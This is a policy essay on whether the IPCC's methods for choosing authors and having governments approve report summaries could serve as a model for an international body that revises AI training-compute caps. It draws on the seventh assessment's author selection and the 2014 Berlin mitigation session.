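# IPCC author selection and government approval as a model for reviewing AI compute thresholds

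## The IPCC, AI compute thresholds and the reason for comparing them

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the international body that assesses climate science for governments. Scientists write its reports, and government delegates then go through each report's summary line by line until they agree on the wording. The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988, and negotiators at the UN climate conferences use its findings.

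Several writers on AI policy have proposed a similar body for artificial intelligence. It might review a compute threshold, a limit on the amount of computation used to build an AI model. The threshold needs regular revision because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation, and an international limit also needs governments to support each revision. The IPCC has decades of experience getting governments to endorse technical findings, but it is slow and has never had to keep a legal limit up to date.

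### Training compute and what a limit on it does

Developers train a large AI model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process. The unit is the FLOP, which is one operation, such as a multiplication. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^25 FLOP is ten million billion billion operations.

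*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, explains why compute is a practical measure for regulators. More training compute has tended to produce more capable models, a pattern called scaling laws, and more capable models can carry more risk. Compute also requires specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, so inspectors may be able to detect and count it, whereas there is no standard way to measure the quality of training data. But the link between compute and capability is only an observed pattern, and some researchers think it is too weak for compute to serve as a proxy for risk. There is also a dispute about whether to count only the first long phase of training or also the later refinement and the computing that a model does in use.

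The rules that apply above a compute threshold matter as much as where the threshold is set. The European Union's AI Act classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as having "systemic risk" and gives their developers extra duties. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report to the US government on training above 10^26 FLOP. A compute cap is stricter because it forbids training above the threshold. One draft treaty, by the researcher Tolga Bilge, would reserve training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and prohibit it for everyone above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, international rules would begin at thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold spread that suggests there is little agreement on where the danger starts.

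Governments are likely to fight harder over a compute cap than over a reporting threshold, because a mistake in setting the cap is more serious. A misplaced reporting threshold leads to some extra paperwork or a missed report, while a misplaced cap stops a legitimate project or allows the capability that the treaty exists to prevent.

### Why a fixed number loosens

Algorithmic efficiency means how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. Suppose today's best methods need T FLOP to reach some capability, and a treaty caps compute at T to hold developers at that level. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, developers will need only T/g FLOP to reach the same capability after one year, and T/g^t after t years. The cap must fall by the same factor each year to hold capability constant.

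To stay equally strict when g = 3, a cap of 10^25 FLOP has to drop to about 3.3 × 10^24 after one year, 1.1 × 10^24 after two and 3.7 × 10^23 after three. If the parties leave the treaty cap at 10^25 for those three years, a developer can lawfully train a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP with the original methods, 27 times the cap.

The value 3 is only an illustration, and how well anyone knows g is a separate question. The formula also simplifies by treating g as a single number for every capability and model size, and by ignoring abilities that users add after training.

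The 10^26 threshold in the Biden order illustrates the drift. It looked high in 2023, but Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less compute than that. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute, because a dangerous model might soon fit inside a computing cluster that nobody monitors. This is only a forum comment, but the worry follows from the arithmetic above.

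A regulator may also want to raise a threshold that triggers duties. As chips get cheaper and budgets grow, more models cross a fixed line, some of them unremarkable, and the regulator may receive more reports than it can handle. This reason for raising the number doesn't apply to a cap, which no model may lawfully cross. A cap still needs to keep being lowered, at least until the parties decide that they can handle the capability safely.

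Proposals differ on how often to do this. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who drafted a treaty for a global cap, would have the parties meet at least once a year. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute thresholds in regulation, suggest revising as often as every couple of months. With g = 3, a cap loosens threefold over a year and by about a fifth over two months.

### How the IPCC makes a report

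The IPCC's Panel is its plenary of 195 member governments, which meets at least once a year and decides by consensus on the budget, the procedures and the outline of each report. It also elects a Bureau of scientists, currently 34, who lead the work without pay from the IPCC. Three working groups cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change and adaptation to them, and mitigation, meaning ways to limit climate change. Each group has its own Bureau of co-chairs and vice-chairs. Hundreds of volunteer authors write the chapters. They assess what others have published, without doing new research, and state how sure they are in calibrated language, a fixed vocabulary in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. Each government names a focal point, the national office that nominates experts and submits the government's comments on drafts.

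One full set of reports takes an assessment cycle of five to eight years. The sixth began with the election of a Bureau in October 2015 and produced its last report in March 2023. Within a cycle the IPCC may also write a special report on a single issue. The procedure is much the same for both, and Appendix A to the principles that govern the organisation's work, in the version that the IPCC (2013) agreed at Batumi, lays it down:

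1. A scoping meeting drafts an outline. The Panel decides whether to go ahead, and agrees the scope, schedule and budget.
2. Governments, observer organisations and Bureau members nominate experts. The Bureau of the working group in charge picks the authors, with an eye to their range of views, regions and experience.
3. The authors write a first draft, and outside experts review it, normally for eight weeks.
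4. The authors revise the draft and add a first version of the Summary for Policymakers, the short text for governments. Experts and governments comment on both for at least eight weeks.
5. The authors prepare final drafts, and governments comment in writing on the summary.
6. Delegates meet in plenary, with authors present, to approve the summary and accept the report beneath it.

The IPCC gives "approval", "adoption" and "acceptance" exact meanings. Governments approve the Summary for Policymakers, which means they discuss it in detail and agree on it line by line. Adoption goes section by section, roughly a page at a time, and applies mainly to the longer part of the Synthesis Report, which draws together the findings of a whole cycle. Governments accept the chapters without such discussion, agreeing that they give "a comprehensive, objective and balanced view" of the subject. The cover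 must then describe the report as accepted by the working group "but not approved in detail".

If a body reviewed a compute threshold this way, the proposed new number would be one line in a summary, and the estimate of g behind it would fill part of a chapter. Governments would debate that line but accept the chapter as a whole. The main safeguard for the science is that the summary must agree with the chapters, and authors attend the session to check that it does. The same rules weaken this safeguard by letting authors change chapters after acceptance when that is needed to make them consistent with the summary.

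In a factsheet on the process, the IPCC (2024) says that government endorsement underpins a report's authority and that line-by-line discussion makes the summary clearer and more direct. This is the IPCC's view of its own process, and the record of actual sessions is a better guide.

The IPCC also has a lighter procedure for Technical Papers. Authors go through two rounds of comment, each lasting at least four weeks, and then finalize the text in consultation with the Bureau, without a vote or approval in plenary. The Bureau can have a government's objection recorded in a footnote if the text does not reflect it. This procedure looks suited to a number that needs frequent updating, but a threshold review would exist mostly to take in new evidence, and a Technical Paper may only use material that earlier IPCC reports have already assessed.

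### Proposals for an AI counterpart

The fullest early proposal was *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), by a group that included university researchers and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It described a Commission on Frontier AI that would build expert consensus on the opportunities and risks of advanced systems, and named the IPCC among its models. It said the commission might copy the IPCC's line-by-line approval if legitimacy were the main concern. Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis have also recommended that a UN scientific panel on AI involve policymakers as the IPCC does. The UN General Assembly created such a panel in August 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI panel), which assesses evidence but does not set rules.

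Ho and colleagues had reservations about their own comparison. Climate scientists had a large and settled literature before governments took up their findings, and one recent IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 papers. There was little research on the risks of advanced AI in 2023, and they worried that government-nominated experts would have no established discipline to protect them from political pressure. They concluded that the pace of change might require less formal advisory panels with less political authority.

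They also gave standard-setting to a separate organisation, and here the analogy with the IPCC is weakest. The IPCC (2021) describes its assessments as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Its authors may report how much warming a given emissions path would cause, but they do not tell governments which path to take. An AI panel on the same terms could estimate g, or report which capabilities developers can now reach with 10^24 FLOP, but someone else would have to turn those findings into a limit.

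As of December 2026 no international body appears to have the power to set a binding compute cap. The EU's threshold is law across its member states, but crossing it only triggers duties. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first legally binding international treaty on the subject, contains no cap. Many of the other international efforts rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles, as Scholefield and colleagues noted in 2025. The most recent industry proposal is also voluntary. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each laboratory adopt "common limits" and not cross them until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Those limits would rest partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first phase of training. Kaplan welcomed the effort but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Chatham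 House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) is pessimistic about stronger measures, suggesting that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis. An IPCC-style body for reviewing a cap would therefore still need a treaty to serve.

### Speed, credibility and acceptance

Three tests serve to judge how well the IPCC's arrangement would do the job.

Speed means the review lag, the time from the latest evidence that a review considers to the day its revised threshold takes effect. If the lag is L years and the reviewers make no allowance for it, the new cap is too loose by a factor of g^L on its first day. With g = 3, a lag of six months gives a factor of 1.7, a lag of two years gives 9, and a full assessment cycle of five years would give 243. The IPCC's minimum comment periods are six weeks for experts and eight weeks for each of the two later rounds, a total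 of 22 weeks, although the Panel can shorten them. In 22 weeks, the cap would loosen by a factor of about 1.6.

A finding is credible with experts if people who know the evidence, including those who would have picked a different number, recognise it as a fair account of that evidence. This depends heavily on who writes the finding and what data they can see. Credibility with experts can conflict with the other tests. In 2023, Ho and colleagues expected that broad representation of countries might make it harder to reach a meaningful scientific consensus, and that wide membership would slow standard-setting. They were reasoning about a body that did not exist, so the IPCC's history is a better source of evidence.

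Governments would have to endorse the findings behind a compute cap and then comply with the cap, whereas the IPCC needs them only to endorse its findings. When the US government announced in January 2026 that it would withdraw, the IPCC replied that participation was voluntary and open to all, and continued work on its reports. A compute cap could hardly work without a country whose companies train many of the most capable models.

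A failure to reach consensus also affects a compute cap differently from a climate assessment. Governments in the IPCC do sometimes fail to agree. In December 2026 they agreed a budget for the following year but again put off the timetable for their main reports, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). During such delays, the last climate assessment remains about as accurate as it was. A cap that isn't updated gets weaker every month, so a government that wants a looser limit can get one just by keeping the others from agreeing.

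## Choosing authors: the IPCC's seventh assessment, 2025

In 2025 the IPCC's Bureau picked 664 people, many of them nominated by governments, to write and oversee the main reports of its current assessment, the seventh. An AI body that picked people this way would have far fewer candidates, because few people have published estimates of algorithmic efficiency.

### From the call to the author list

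On 7 March 2025 the IPCC wrote to every government's focal point, asking for nominations for three roles by 17 April. Coordinating lead authors run a chapter, usually in pairs, while lead authors write its sections. Review editors check that the authors deal properly with comments on their drafts. Candidates were told to expect four author meetings by 2027 or 2028, with all the work in English (IPCC, 2025). The IPCC expected governments and observer organisations to pay their own nominees' travel costs, with a trust fund for authors from poorer countries. By August the IPCC was short of money and warned governments that it could not guarantee this help (IPCC, 2025).

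Scientists usually apply through the focal point of the country where they work. The focal point assesses the applications and sends a subset to the IPCC (Tandon 2025, *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*). This filter is stricter in some countries than in others. *The Order of Scientific Assessment* (Hughes 2024), a study based partly on interviews with IPCC participants, reports that the British government received 154 applications for the fifth assessment and forwarded all of them after a small panel had reviewed them. By contrast, in an IPCC survey about the fourth assessment, half of the focal points that replied from developing countries and economies in transition (mostly former communist states) had nominated nobody, compared with under a tenth of those from developed countries. Only 38 of the 194 member governments answered, and Hughes suspects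 that those that didn't answer nominated even less often.

If a focal point is inactive, experts can still be nominated in two ways. Universities, research networks and other organisations that the Panel has admitted to its meetings as observers can nominate experts directly. Future Earth, an international research network, nominated 27 people for the seventh assessment, and five were selected. Bureau members can also nominate experts, and are supposed to do so to fill gaps in their own regions.

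Under section 4.3.2 of Appendix A, the IPCC's procedural rules, the Bureau should choose authors who represent a range of views, expertise and regions, with a balance of men and women and a mix of newcomers and people who have served before. They should include "at least one and normally two or more from developing countries", a rule the IPCC applies to each chapter. The Bureau may also choose people who were not nominated but whom it knows through their publications.

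Working Group I, which covers the physical science, had 1,019 nominees for ten chapters. The IPCC's *Report by Working Group I* (2025) gives the dates:

1. From 18 to 25 April, support staff compiled the nominations and mapped the nominees' expertise by keyword.
2. By 19 May, Bureau members had each looked for 15 suitable people per chapter. By 2 June they had cut this to three possible coordinating lead authors, five or more lead authors and one review editor.
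3. On 6 June the co-chairs circulated proposed teams, and on 10 June the group's Bureau agreed on the coordinating lead authors.
4. After another round of comments, the group's Bureau met in Geneva on 30 June and 1 July to settle the teams. The full Bureau considered all three working groups' lists on 2 July.

Two of the people chosen for Working Group I declined, and its Bureau replaced them. The working groups reported their selections to the Panel when it met in Lima at the end of October. The invitations had gone out months earlier, so governments were hearing about a choice that the Bureau had already made. Governments can still apply pressure through the Bureau, whose members they elect. Hughes reports that Working Group I had to reconsider the geographical balance of its list during the fifth assessment.

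The call and selection took almost 17 weeks, and the authors first met on 1 December, nearly nine months after the call. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year (g = 3), a compute cap loosens by a factor of about 2.2 in that time. The wait delays the next revision if the body recruits a new team each time, though it is not strictly part of the review lag, because authors can use evidence that appears after their appointment. A standing group of authors, with a few members replaced each year, would avoid most of the delay.

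### Two ways of counting the authors

The Bureau selected the 664 authors and review editors from 3,771 nominees, more than five for each place. The IPCC (2025) reported that 51% of those selected came from developing countries and economies in transition and that 46% were women. The figures for the sixth assessment were 44% and 33%.

Tandon's analysis for the climate news site Carbon Brief gives a lower figure of 42% for authors at institutions in the global south. Most of the difference arises because Tandon counted authors by workplace, while the IPCC counts them by citizenship, a practice that Carbon Brief's *The gender, nationality and institution of IPCC AR6 scientists* noted for the previous cycle. Tandon used workplaces because she wanted to compare all the assessments since 1990, and the older author lists do not give citizenship. When she counted the new teams by citizenship, they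 were evenly split between north and south. The IPCC's category also includes economies in transition, while Tandon puts all of Europe in the north, but this accounts for only about one percentage point of the difference.

Whether authors are counted by citizenship or by where they work matters a good deal for some countries. Of the 59 authors who work in the UK, 28 are citizens of other countries. Saudi institutions employ 13 authors, of whom five are Saudi citizens. Citizenship may be some guide to whose experience a chapter draws on, but an author's employer and research funders are usually in the country where the author works. An AI body that counted only citizenship could meet a regional target with people who all worked for American companies.

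Figures in the IPCC's *Report by Working Group III* (2025), the group that covers mitigation, and in its Working Group I counterpart also show whom the Bureau favoured. The percentages below, calculated from those figures, are the share of nominees who were chosen.

| Nominees | Chosen for Working Group I | Chosen for Working Group III |
|---|---|---|
| All | 19% | 18% |
| From developing countries and economies in transition | 18% | 19% |
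| Women | 26% | 20% |
| New to IPCC authorship | 14% | 20% |

Candidates from developing countries and economies in transition were selected at about the same rate as other candidates. In Working Group I, their share of authors rose from 42% to 46% between the two assessments, while their share of nominees rose from 40% to 48%. The gain in authors therefore seems to have come from their larger share of nominees, which the IPCC had tried to increase by helping to run nearly 20 regional webinars during the nomination period. Experience counted heavily in Working Group I, where 43% of nominees who had served before were selected.

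### The United States without federal nominations

The US government nominated no authors for the seventh assessment, according to E&E News' *The IPCC said humans cause climate change*. In February 2025 the government had kept its delegation away from the meeting in Hangzhou, China, where the Panel agreed on the outlines of the reports. That month, Working Group III also lost its American support staff when their contract ended.

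American universities used the observer route instead. Several that had already registered with the IPCC as observers formed the U.S. Academic Alliance for the IPCC. On 20 March, with four weeks of the nomination period left, the alliance and the American Geophysical Union (AGU), a scientific society, opened a website where researchers could put themselves forward (AGU, *New US Academic Alliance for the IPCC opens critical nomination access*, 2025).

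It worked fairly well. Tandon counts 55 authors at US institutions, second only to the UK, though down from 74 in the sixth assessment. The loss was heaviest among government scientists. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the federal weather and ocean agency, went from eight authors to one, who was due to retire at the end of April. Some Americans writing a special report on cities have relied on philanthropic money to attend meetings, according to Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work*.

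An AI body would need a similar second route for nominating authors, since a government that disliked the cap could decline to nominate anyone. This route would protect the supply of experts, but it would not make the government more likely to accept the resulting number. The government might also find it easier to dismiss a report by people it had not nominated.

### Whether balanced lists give balanced influence

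Authors from developed countries can have more say even when an author list is evenly balanced. The IPCC tries to pair a coordinating lead author from a developed country with one from a developing country or an economy in transition, but Hughes's interviews all indicated that the developed-country author leads. Chapter teams also recruit contributing authors, who supply text or data without attending the meetings and tend to be colleagues or contacts of the appointed authors. In the first four assessments, 90% of these contributors came from industrialised countries.

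Participants disagree about the cause. In a 2010 survey, one coordinating lead author complained that half the lead authors on the chapter were not competent, and a lead author from a developing country admitted to having been out of their depth. In a later survey, an African woman who considered herself as qualified as her colleagues wrote, "I was never listened to". Hughes puts more weight on resources. Authors from poorer countries often lack access to journals, fast internet and the research assistants that many of their colleagues have, and some people can't keep up with discussions in quick English. These are personal accounts, many of them more than a decade old, and they can't establish how much each cause contributes or rule out that both explanations could be true of the same chapter.

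The concentration is easier to measure in the Summary for Policymakers. Hughes found in *The Politics of Approval* (2024) that 14 countries supplied 60% of the authors who drafted the summaries in the fifth and sixth assessments. The US supplied 14%, and Germany and the UK 10% each. By convention each chapter sends two authors, and the organisers look for people who can summarise clearly and explain findings to delegates in confident English. All but one of the 14 countries had a co-chair or another Bureau member. The 60% figure shows that the IPCC's balance rules have not spread the drafting very widely, but it does not prove that drafting is more concentrated than authorship in general, since rich countries also supply many of the IPCC's authors overall.

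There is also evidence that an author's location affects the text. Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, studied governments' comments on the draft summary about mitigation in the sixth assessment. For 3,646 comments, they recorded whether the authors changed the text in response, and what share of the authors responsible for that passage worked in the commenting country. Their main model is:

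probability of acceptance = β × share of authors from the commenting country + country effect + passage effect

The country effect controls for general advantages, such as a ministry having more staff to write good comments, and the passage effect controls for some passages being easier to change than others. For university authors, β was 0.007 per percentage point, so a ten-point rise in a country's share was associated with a rise of about seven points in its chance of success. The predicted chance rose from 43% for a government with no university authors on the passage to 63% for one with about a third of them.

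Crippa and Bayer don't think that governments pressure authors directly. They found no clear effect for authors outside research, a group that includes ministry staff, and suggest that academics favour their home government because it can help their careers and fund their field. But their model doesn't exclude a more innocent explanation, which is that a country with a lot of expertise in wind power, say, may supply both the people who write the passage on wind and unusually good comments about it. Crippa and Bayer also ran an experiment in which 167 IPCC authors judged invented comments with randomly assigned nationalities. The participants did not favour their own governments, but the experiment was too small to detect a modest bias, and they decided alone, without a full report to check against. The link between location and acceptance looks solid, but the reason for it is uncertain.

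For a compute threshold, the sensitive passage would be the one that states g. If half the people drafting it worked in the United States, American comments might have an advantage there, however balanced the report's authorship was overall. An AI body could reduce this risk by applying its regional rule to the few people who draft that passage, and by publishing each comment with the authors' response, as the IPCC does after it finishes a report.

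### The people who estimate algorithmic efficiency

Very few people have published estimates of g. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, produced an early one for image recognition in 2020. Two researchers at Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, published another in 2022. In 2024 Epoch and FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a joint estimate for language models with nine authors. These included both Epoch researchers from the 2022 paper, so the three well-known papers had only eleven authors between them. Outside the US, researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Chinese company ModelBest estimated in 2024 how quickly models were shrinking for a given level of performance, which is related to g but different from it.

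This short list doesn't cover the whole field, which has probably grown since. Even so, the field is tiny compared with the 1,019 nominees for a single IPCC working group. The three organisations behind the first three papers are American, although many of Epoch's staff work in other countries. Funding is concentrated too. OpenAI paid for its own research. Epoch's main funder has been Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, which has also supported FutureTech.

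In such a small field, researchers writing a chapter on efficiency would largely be assessing their own papers. This happens in the IPCC as well. Of the IPCC authors Crippa and Bayer surveyed, 49% had faced, or heard colleagues describe, a conflict between a report's integrity and promoting their own research. But an IPCC chapter usually has enough other authors and papers to reduce the problem. Employees of AI companies might know more, because companies hold much of the best data, but their employers would have a direct interest in the cap. The IPCC does not exclude people with such employers. Its last mitigation report had authors from Saudi Aramco, Chevron and Toyota, and the IPCC now checks every appointee for conflicts of interest.

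### Balance without a quota

The political case for including many countries is strong. Bert Bolin, the IPCC's first chairman, said that many countries "simply do not trust assessments" in which their own scientists and policymakers had no part. A compute cap would bind countries that have never trained a large model but might want to, and they would have reason to distrust a number chosen in a few American offices.

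Wider membership can also improve the analysis. In the second assessment, in the 1990s, a chapter on the costs of climate change valued a human life at $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in developing ones. Developing countries objected, and the report stalled at approval. A more varied group of authors might have anticipated the objection. Estimates of g involve similar, though less offensive, choices. Someone has to decide which tests count as measuring "the same capability", and tests mainly in English could miss gains that matter elsewhere. Researchers who share data, methods and a funder may also make the same mistake without noticing it.

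The objection to a quota is practical. If only a few dozen people can do the work, reserving half the places for regions with almost none of them will produce some authors in name only, and the author list will misrepresent who wrote the chapter. The IPCC's milder norm might not widen the group much either. The IPCC counts China as a developing country, so two authors from Tsinghua would satisfy the norm without adding anyone from Africa, Latin America or the rest of Asia.

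I would still keep the norm for an AI body, as an aim rather than a quota, but define expertise more broadly. People can judge an estimate of g without having published one. Statisticians can check the models behind it, economists have long experience of measuring productivity, and engineers who train models know which improvements are real. People with these skills work in many more countries. Limiting how many authors may share an employer or main funder would probably do more for independence than a regional rule. The UN AI panel similarly allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation.

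Training can slowly enlarge the pool of potential authors. For the seventh assessment, the International Centre for Theoretical Physics (ICTP) and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, recruited 57 early-career researchers from developing countries and economies in transition as "chapter scientists". ICTP's *Global Climate Excellence* describes how they give chapter teams technical help and coordinate their work. The charity Wellcome pays for their stipends, equipment and travel over four years. The scheme received more than 5,000 applications, which suggests that the shortage is often of paid posts rather than willing people. It gives coordinating lead authors from poorer countries some of the help that their colleagues already have, and ICTP expects some of the 57 to become lead authors themselves. An AI body could pay for similar posts and have the researchers reproduce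 the main estimates of g from the original data, which would both train them and check the estimates.

Review editors offer a quicker way to bring in more countries. The IPCC introduced them in 1999, after disputes over the second assessment, including the one about the value of a life. A chapter normally has two to four, one of them an independent expert, and they may not write or review the material they oversee. An AI body could draw most of its review editors from neighbouring fields and from countries with no specialists in g, without taking places from the people doing the estimates. Review editors do not always ensure that errors are corrected. In the fourth assessment, two reviewers questioned a false claim about how fast Himalayan glaciers were melting, and one supplied references, but the claim stayed in the published report. A review editor for a compute threshold should therefore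 have the power to hold back a chapter until its authors have answered every serious objection to their estimate of g.

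## Line-by-line approval: the Berlin session on climate mitigation, 2014

When government delegates go through a Summary for Policymakers, they may remove text they can't agree on. The best-known example is the April 2014 session in Berlin on the mitigation summary, where delegates removed four figures comparing groups of countries and most of a section on international cooperation. The authors could refuse wording that their chapters did not support, but they could not stop governments from removing well-supported text.

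### How a session works

Governments were already submitting a final round of written comments when the IPCC (2011) wrote the practice into its rules. By the time the Berlin session opened, governments and experts had submitted more than 38,000 comments, according to the *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks. Authors can learn from such comments which disputes to expect. In one comment that Hughes collected for *The Politics of Approval*, a government complained that the Berlin draft left out the role of Asian coal in rising emissions. Another government asked the authors to delete a phrase about fast-growing emissions in countries without targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty.

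The drafting authors have about two weeks to respond. They do much of the rewriting at the venue in the last few days, and governments often see the revised text only a day, or even an hour, before the session opens. If the co-chairs release the text early, delegates have time to prepare stronger objections, but delegates may begin the session by complaining if it comes late.

A session normally lasts about five days. Staff project the text onto a screen and highlight the passage under discussion in yellow. One of its authors explains it, delegates ask for the floor, and the chair presses them to propose exact wording. The authors then say whether each proposal is consistent with the report's chapters. The introduction alone can take hours, because every delegation can have an opinion on it.

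When the plenary cannot agree, the chair can move the dispute to a contact group, usually co-chaired by one developed and one developing country. Smaller disputes go to a "huddle" under a Bureau member, sometimes in a corridor. Delegates question the authors directly about what a term means and what it might imply for treaty negotiations. The authors may leave the room to redraft or consult colleagues, and delegates may photograph a proposed sentence and send it home for instructions. The plenary still has to approve whatever the group agrees. At a session in Madrid in 1995, the Saudi delegation missed a huddle and then objected in plenary to the text it produced.

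In practice, the authors judge whether a change fits the evidence, so a delegate who wants to add a claim has to convince them. The IPCC's rules on keeping the summary consistent with the chapters provide only for consulting the coordinating lead authors. In Berlin, the United States wanted to say that gases other than carbon dioxide made up about 25% of cumulative greenhouse gas emissions since 1970. An author replied that researchers had not worked out cumulative totals for those gases to the same degree, and the plenary settled on a statement about annual emissions instead.

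The authors have much less power over deletions. A shorter summary can still agree with the chapters, so the authors can't reject a cut as unsupported by the evidence. They can only argue that it removes something important.

Because the Panel works by consensus, a single government can hold up a sentence. The IPCC can get around an isolated objector by recording its dissent. In Madrid, Saudi Arabia withdrew an objection when it faced being the only country named in a footnote. Recording dissent is harder to use against a dozen governments, or against one that doesn't mind the publicity.

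When authors edit the chapters to match the approved summary, they have to list the edits in writing for the Panel. The IPCC's *Changes to the Underlying Scientific-Technical Assessment* (2022), from the report on climate impacts, is a table that lists each edit with its summary passage, chapter, page and line. The Berlin session produced a similar IPCC list in 2014. In the list for the 2022 mitigation report, the mitigation group's co-chairs called such edits "tricklebacks". An AI body could easily copy this practice, which would let outsiders check whether governments' wording had led to changes in the estimate of algorithmic efficiency.

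### The dispute over income groups

The draft summary in Berlin sorted countries into four World Bank categories: low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high income. These categories did not match the division between developed and developing countries that climate diplomacy had used since 1992. The UN climate convention of that year expects developed countries to lead in cutting emissions, and the Kyoto Protocol set targets only for them. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, pointed out that China had become the largest emitter of carbon by 2014. Governments were also negotiating a new agreement, due in Paris the following year, that might abandon the division.

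Grouping countries by income would have split the developing countries. Diego Pacheco, the head of Bolivia's delegation, said these countries worried that industrialised countries would use the four groups to reopen the question of how to share the burden. Ottmar Edenhofer, a German economist and one of the working group's three co-chairs, gave a similar explanation in remarks published in Business Insider's *We're Probably Doomed On Climate*. He said governments felt the figures could harm them by making them look responsible for emissions.

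The authors gave the contact group several reasons for grouping countries by income. Researchers already used income widely, and it explained a country's emissions better than any other indicator the authors had assessed. Using four groups kept the countries within each group as similar as possible and the groups as different as possible. Sorting countries only into developed and developing would hide the poorest ones, whose emissions had stayed low.

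Their opponents had technical objections as well as political ones. They said that income did not capture history and other aspects of development, and that a World Bank classification had no place in climate policy. Third World Resurgence, a magazine sympathetic to developing countries, reported the complaint that the new categories had replaced the usual ones. Opponents also argued that sorting countries by income at a single date would bias the results.

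The objection about bias has some merit. If the authors sort countries by income at the end of the period, a country that grew rich quickly while its emissions soared will be placed in a higher income group, and its emissions growth will be counted there. Part of that group's apparent growth then comes from how the authors sorted the countries.

The contact group met over three days. Some countries offered a footnote explaining that the groups had no meaning outside the report, but others rejected this as insufficient. On the last day the authors proposed keeping four similar groups and dropping the word "income" from the section, except in a footnote on method, but that failed too. On the Friday evening, a day before the session was due to end, Edenhofer told the plenary that there was no consensus and proposed that the group meet again to delete the figures.

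### What the delegates cut and what they kept

The four figures showed:

- total carbon dioxide emissions by region
- total greenhouse gas emissions by income group
- trends in greenhouse gas emissions by income group
- carbon dioxide from fossil fuels by income group, counted both where the emissions occur and where people consume the resulting goods

The group could not agree on replacement text, partly because many participants also opposed the terms "developed countries" and "developing countries". The authors therefore proposed cutting two paragraphs and part of a third. One country asked that the summary at least cite the chapters behind the missing material. China, India, Saudi Arabia and others objected, and delegates agreed to delete the references to two chapter sections that used income categories. Germany also tried and failed to restore a sentence from an earlier draft, which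 said that ten countries accounted for about 70% of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry.

Some of the cuts did not help the countries that had asked for them. Counting emissions by consumption shifts some responsibility from exporters such as China to the richer countries that buy their goods. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that many delegates regretted losing that comparison.

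Elsewhere, delegates usually changed the wording and kept most of the finding:

| Subject | Draft | Approved text |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in emissions | Faster in 2000–2010 than in each of the previous three decades | Continued growth over 1970–2010, with larger absolute increases towards the end |
| Fossil fuels | 80% of the growth in emissions from 2000 to 2010 | About 78% of the growth from 1970 to 2010, and a similar share from 2000 to 2010 |
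| Carbon dioxide since 1750 | More than half in the last 40 years, with totals in tonnes | About half in the last 40 years, without those totals |
| Ending fossil-fuel subsidies | Significant cuts in emissions by mid-century, at negative social cost | Cuts in emissions by mid-century |
| Keeping warming below 2°C | Global emissions 40–70% lower by 2050 | The same range, with more detail on other scenarios |

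Some of these changes made the text vaguer, but the finding about 2°C stayed in, even though several developing countries called it prescriptive and wanted the numbers removed. Rich countries also asked for deletions. The United States preferred to delete a footnote estimating how much ending fossil-fuel subsidies would reduce emissions, because its own estimate was higher.

The income groups stayed in the chapters and in the Technical Summary, a longer summary that governments accept without line-by-line approval. In its official report of the session, the IPCC (2014) listed reservations about the groups from thirteen delegations. Bolivia thought such categories unsuitable for policymaking, though it conceded that the scientific literature accepted them.

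Keeping the income analysis in the chapters only partly made up for cutting it from the summary. Authors told Hughes that usually only reviewers, colleagues and students read a whole chapter. A minister's adviser who read only the summary approved in Berlin would not have learned that the analysis existed.

### Political interference or shared ownership

Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist, and Zou Ji led the chapter on international cooperation. Five days after the session, Stavins wrote to the co-chairs, and he later published the letter in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (Stavins, 2014). According to the letter, the plenary reached his section at about 10 p.m. on the Friday and gave a contact group two hours to find acceptable text. At about 3 a.m. the plenary approved a version with almost 75% of the text removed, including nearly all the explanations and examples.

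Stavins wrote that the process had "built political credibility by sacrificing scientific integrity". He blamed the procedure, not individuals or any set of countries. He thought it created a conflict of interest because many delegates were climate negotiators and the text assessed research on their own negotiations.

In a letter of reply, the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2* (2014), the co-chairs pointed out that the authors had also agreed to the final text, and that the deletions had not affected the substance of the chapters. The first point is weaker than it sounds, because the authors had to choose after midnight between a short section and perhaps none at all, which left them no bargaining power.

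Two commentaries in the journal *Science* that July took different views of the income dispute. David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi, who had worked on chapters that used the income data, helped publish the deleted material, which they considered useful knowledge that policymakers had lost. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, who had also helped write the report, called the grouping of countries "perhaps the single most contentious issue" because of its link to national commitments under the coming agreement. In their view, the way authors arrange accurate data can have political implications, so a dispute about the arrangement is not simply one between science and politics.

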